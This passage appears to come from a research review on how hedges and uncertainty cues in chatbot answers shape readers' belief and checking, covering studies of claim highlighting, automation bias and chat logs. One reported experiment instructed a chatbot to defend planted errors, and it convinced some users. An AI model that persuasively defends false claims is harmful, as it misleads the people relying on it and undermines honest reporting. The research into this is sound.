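Band and colleagues ran a claim-by-claim test on 500 biographies, but with a language model in place of human readers. Claude 2 split each biography into claims and gave each one a probability, using a list of what common phrases mean to people. By this measure, hedging reduced the calibration error from 60 points to 27. That result describes an ideal reader who matches every hedge to the right claim and gives it its usual meaning. The three views differ on whether human readers do this.

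In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a model's answers into single claims, checked each against sources such as Wikipedia, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance. A false date of birth became "I am not sure when [a person] was born." They then put the claims back together and trained the model on the result. They also trained it to avoid versions in which the admissions had replaced true claims.

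Before training, biographies by Mistral 7B, a small model, contained an average of 27.9 false claims and 17.7 true ones. After training, they contained 6.5 false claims, 12.3 true ones and 6.3 expressions of uncertainty. Readers would see far fewer errors, but also almost a third fewer true claims.

An admission of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she was born", differs from a hedge because it leaves out the doubtful claim. Readers of "She was probably born in 1974" may later remember the date without the "probably". The admission avoids that risk, but it also leaves readers without a date to check or use as a first guess.

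In Yang and colleagues' human evaluation, raters scored answers for helpfulness and fluency. They found answers most helpful when the training had aimed for uncertainty in 20% of the claims. When the target was 60%, answers scored noticeably lower on both measures. So readers seem to dislike very frequent expressions of uncertainty, but helpfulness ratings don't show what they believed.

Other researchers have moved away from verbal hedges. *LoVeC* (2025) describes how to train models to attach a numerical confidence score to each statement as they write. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out that hedged answers are often hard to use in later tasks, and explore the trade-off between how specific an answer is and how likely it is to be true. With this approach, a model unsure of the year might give only the decade.

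### Belief in single claims

Do and Geyer's study of that kind of rewording comes closest to directly testing how readers treat doubtful claims in a long answer. They showed 148 IBM employees four biographies each. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement, chosen at random from its true and false claims, was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

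Five groups each saw the biographies in a different form. The first saw the original text. The second saw the false claims highlighted in orange, and the third saw the true claims highlighted in blue. For the fourth, the researchers cut the false claims and left a mark where they had been. The fifth saw vaguer versions of the false claims, so that a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move "to another country in the 1950s".

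| | Original text | False claims highlighted | True claims highlighted | False claims cut | False claims made vague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged the statement correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

Human annotators had checked every claim, and the highlights matched their judgments, so anyone who relied on the highlights could have answered almost every question correctly. But people who saw the false claims in orange were right only 66% of the time, which was significantly worse than when those claims were cut or made vague and no better than with the original text. Many of them must have overlooked, misunderstood or distrusted the highlights. They also opened Wikipedia less often, perhaps because they relied on the colours instead of checking,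 but this difference was not significant.

These results count against the view that readers discount doubtful claims, at least when colour marks the doubt. They don't support the third view either, since trust in the system was the same with and without orange highlights. But orange highlights did lower trust in Li and Aral's much larger experiment, and Do and Geyer's groups of about 30 people could easily have been too small to show a similar effect.

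The vague versions did best, but they don't show how hedging affects belief. Phrases like "sort of" and "another country in the 1950s" make a claim less precise, not less certain. Readers who later judged the statement about Paris had never seen the AI make it. The researchers had also made sure no false claims remained in the text, which a real system couldn't guarantee.

No published experiment appears to vary verbal hedges claim by claim in a long AI answer and then measure how far people believe each claim. To test this, researchers would have to compare the answer with an unhedged version and ask readers about the hedged claims, other claims in the same sentences, plain claims that depend on the hedged ones, and unrelated plain claims elsewhere. Belief in the hedged claims would show how much readers discount them, and belief in the unrelated claims would show how much the discount spills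 over. The other two groups would show whether readers had worked out what each hedge covered. They would have to ask each person about only a few claims, and only after the text had disappeared from the screen, because people who expect a question about every sentence will start looking for hedges.

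## Whether doubt leads readers to check

A reader who doubts a chatbot's claim about a museum's closing time may still set off without checking, because phoning the museum is a nuisance. If doubt does lead readers to check, a hedge can be useful even when they discount the claim too little, because checking shows them whether it is true. Checking can also restore a reader's confidence in a true claim that a hedge made them doubt. Readers who don't check are left with whatever belief the hedge gave them.

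Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that a check can miss the error. They list 18 studies of how people use AI systems and similar aids. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Researchers therefore often have to guess how a warning changed what people did.

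### Automation bias and complacency

Research on this problem began long before chatbots, with aircraft and other automated equipment. People often follow an automated aid instead of searching and judging for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

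Readers of a chatbot that hedges can make two kinds of error. They make a commission error when they accept a false claim despite its hedge, and an omission error when they treat hedges as alerts and so never check a false claim that has none. Hedges may therefore reduce commission errors but increase omission errors.

People can also use an aid too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 classification, which treats over-reliance ("misuse") and under-reliance ("disuse") as opposite failures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse. A hedge on a true claim is a kind of false alarm, so a chatbot that hedges too many true claims may cause alarm fatigue.

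A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching for an aid's mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on such errors, most of it on software that advises doctors. *Trusting the Tool* reports that the review found that how the advice is presented and how hard it is to verify influence how often people go wrong.

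Some complacency about checking is reasonable. If 90% of a chatbot's unhedged claims are true, a reader has to check ten on average to find one error, and if 99% are true, a hundred. As chatbots become more accurate, each check is less likely to find an error, so it becomes more useful to know which claims to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

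| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But each gap is the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and none, so part of it may come from the right suggestions helping.

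Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the system, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, which stayed at about 7% of assessments, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

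These percentages look low partly because they seem to count all cases, including those where the advice was right. The pathology experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the system's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually have no estimate of their own.

### The cost of a check

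Effort also affects whether people correct newer AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The 12 regular users in the first *U-Lens* study also considered how much effort checking would take. When they doubted a name or date, they most often turned to a web search, which they expected to be quick. When the text was vague, they preferred to ask the chatbot what it meant. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely tried to verify each claim, and might ask for a new version or abandon the passage. If a doubtful point didn't matter much, one user reasonably chose not to check it and would "keep it in mind as uncertain".

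Telling people to check can help. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people given no such instruction. In the same study, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A general reminder that errors are possible may do little, though. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. They found better evidence for descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, which improved error detection in three kinds of task. A hedge on a single claim is more like those descriptions than the general warning, because it shows the reader where to look.

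Another reason to encourage checking is that it can raise belief in true claims, whereas a hedge can only lower belief, whether or not the claim is true. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers, some true and some false. People who saw web search results rated the false answers as less accurate than people who saw only the answers did. Those who ran the searches themselves also rated the true answers as more accurate. However, the search group had to upload a screenshot of their results, so the experiment doesn't show what makes people check.

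### Citation checking after "I'm not sure"

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, which Sohn, Hong and Park presented at a workshop in 2025, reports a pilot experiment that directly tested whether a hedge leads people to check. It had only six participants. Each person saw a chatbot's answers to obscure trivia questions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to adopt each answer as their own. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure". Every answer had a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants couldn't search for anything else.

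Readers opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. This large difference fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people reported doing more searches of their own after first-person hedges. Checking took a single click here, so the hedges probably led to more checking than they would if readers had to find a source themselves.

The effect on adoption was much smaller. Each figure in the table is based on 60 decisions.

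| Answers adopted | With "I'm not sure" | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source supported the answer | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Source was unrelated | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge mainly reduced adoption of answers with unrelated sources. But with the hedge, people adopted six fewer of those answers and four fewer of the others, and a difference of two decisions is far too small to support that conclusion. The researchers report no significance tests.

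The figures are also odd. Of the answers whose source people had opened, they adopted 58% when the source supported the answer and 16% when it was unrelated, as one would expect. Together with the table, this implies that of the answers whose source they had not opened, they adopted about 62% when the source supported the answer and 99% when it was unrelated. People who hadn't looked at the source should have treated both kinds alike. The researchers may have made a reporting error, or a few participants may have behaved unusually.

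An answer that readers rejected for its unrelated source may also have been right, because the researchers balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions. They don't report whether the hedges helped people reject wrong answers. The pilot is a reason to run a larger experiment, and its result on citation checking is more convincing than its result on adoption.

### Replies to hedged answers in real conversations

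Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, together with the user's next message, from ShareChat, which contains conversations that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains conversations that users had agreed to have collected. A language model sorted the replies, counting questions such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" as checking, replies that disputed the answer as challenging, and replies that carried on as accepting. Among the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

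The researchers then compared answers with and without a given feature, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and the stage of the conversation. In the table, 1.10 means that the odds of checking rather than accepting were 10% higher when the answer had that feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
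| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

All of these associations are statistically significant, but those for uncertainty are tiny. In ShareChat, users checked answers containing words of uncertainty about half a percentage point more often and challenged them 0.8 points more often. In WildChat, neither association was significant. The pattern also varied by topic. In technical conversations, users checked hedged answers slightly more and challenged them less. In conversations that began with a request for practical guidance, hedges made no clear difference.

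The true effect of hedges could be even smaller, because chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, and users may check those answers more whether or not they contain a hedge. This could also explain the higher figures for disclaimers and refusals, since users often argue when a chatbot won't do what they asked.

But the effect could also be larger than measured, because the records don't show what people did outside the conversation. Someone who clicked a link, or who looked up a hedged claim, found it was true and carried on, would count as accepting the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants did much of their checking in ways these records would miss. The program that detected uncertainty also made mistakes. When a researcher inspected about 20 answers it had flagged, only 72% expressed uncertainty.

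The study is also limited for long answers because it counted an answer as uncertain if it had a hedge anywhere, and didn't record which claim the user questioned. A user who reads "the bridge may date from 1794" and then asks for a source on the cattle market would count as checking an uncertain answer.

Biswas and Lin's results suggest that the task and the person matter more than the wording in how users reply. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted the next reply better than the features of the answer did, though neither set predicted it well. Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations, with users doing one or the other in at least 70% of the relevant replies in the top tenth of longer conversations. A hedge may mostly help people who already tend to check, by showing them where to start.

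Users also often had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The released records may leave out some sources that users saw.

### Asking the same chatbot

Much of the checking that Biswas and Lin recorded consisted of asking the chatbot about its own answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how this kind of checking can fail in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them.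 They measured over-reliance by how far those errors affected people's final work.

People who relied on the chatbot heavily tended to behave differently from those who relied on it lightly:

| Task | Heavy over-reliance | Light over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
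| Summary | Moved quickly to obvious places on the page and pasted long passages | Read the task first, then made small edits at precise points |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |

The pattern most relevant to hedging appeared in the ranking task, where nine people paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a question to the chatbot. The researchers interpret the pause as doubt, and questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" support this. However, only people who relied heavily on the chatbot showed this pattern. One of them said they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me".

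These people doubted the answer and tried to check it, but they did so by asking the tool that had made the error. A hedge that prompted the same question would have helped them little. Some *U-Lens* participants recognized this risk, and one avoided asking the model that had written the answer because it might "force an explanation that it is correct". Asking again did help in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment with cars, but only because the tool had the correct measurements by then.

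Liu and colleagues' instructions made their chatbot unusually resistant to correction. Without such instructions, a chatbot will sometimes correct itself when someone objects. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have discouraged people from looking elsewhere. The study didn't vary hedges. It also can't show that copying or asking follow-up questions causes over-reliance, because people who know less about a subject may do more of both and miss more errors.

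Uncertainty cues can even replace outside checks, which may be why Villavicencio and colleagues' step-by-step scores led people to click fewer links.

### Three checks in a 40-claim answer

Suppose a reader does check, uses a reliable source and has time to look up three claims. In the earlier example, 4 of the 10 hedged claims were false, and 3 of the 30 plain ones. If each check reveals whether the claim is true, the average number of errors the reader finds depends on which claims they choose:

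| Claims the reader checks | Calculation | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three hedged claims | 3 × 4/10 | 1.2 |
| Three claims at random | 3 × 7/40 | 0.5 |
| Three plain claims | 3 × 3/30 | 0.3 |

Three checks of hedged claims find as many errors as about seven checks of claims chosen at random. They also confirm an average of 1.8 true claims that the reader would otherwise have believed too little. With the beliefs in the example, the hedges alone reduce the number of both false and true claims the reader accepts. The three checks then reduce the number of false claims accepted from 5.3 to 4.4 and raise the number of true ones from 26.3 to 26.9.

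The benefit depends on which claims the chatbot hedges. If it hedged at random, checking the hedged claims would find 0.5 errors, the same as ignoring the hedges. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, three checks guided by the model's own uncertainty would have found 2.1 errors on average, compared with 1.9 for three random checks.

Real checks are also less reliable than this. Participants in the main *U-Lens* experiment often misjudged the points they checked, even with a Wikipedia page to consult. If a check exposed a false claim only 70% of the time, the reader would find 0.8 errors instead of 1.2.

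Looking up all ten hedged claims would find four of the seven errors. The other three are in plain claims, which this reader never checks. The reader might also feel that the whole answer was now safe and trust the plain claims more than before.

A reader who checks only hedged claims also can't learn how often the plain ones are wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI's misleading confidence because they found out the truth after every answer, whether or not the AI had sounded sure. Using one of the three checks on a plain claim would reduce the average number of errors found from 1.2 to 0.9, but over many answers the reader would learn whether the chatbot's plain statements could be trusted.

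A hedged claim in this answer is four times as likely to be false as a plain one, so a plain claim is worth checking first if an error in it would do more than four times as much harm. For example, a plainly stated drug dose may well be worth checking before a hedged claim about who discovered the drug.
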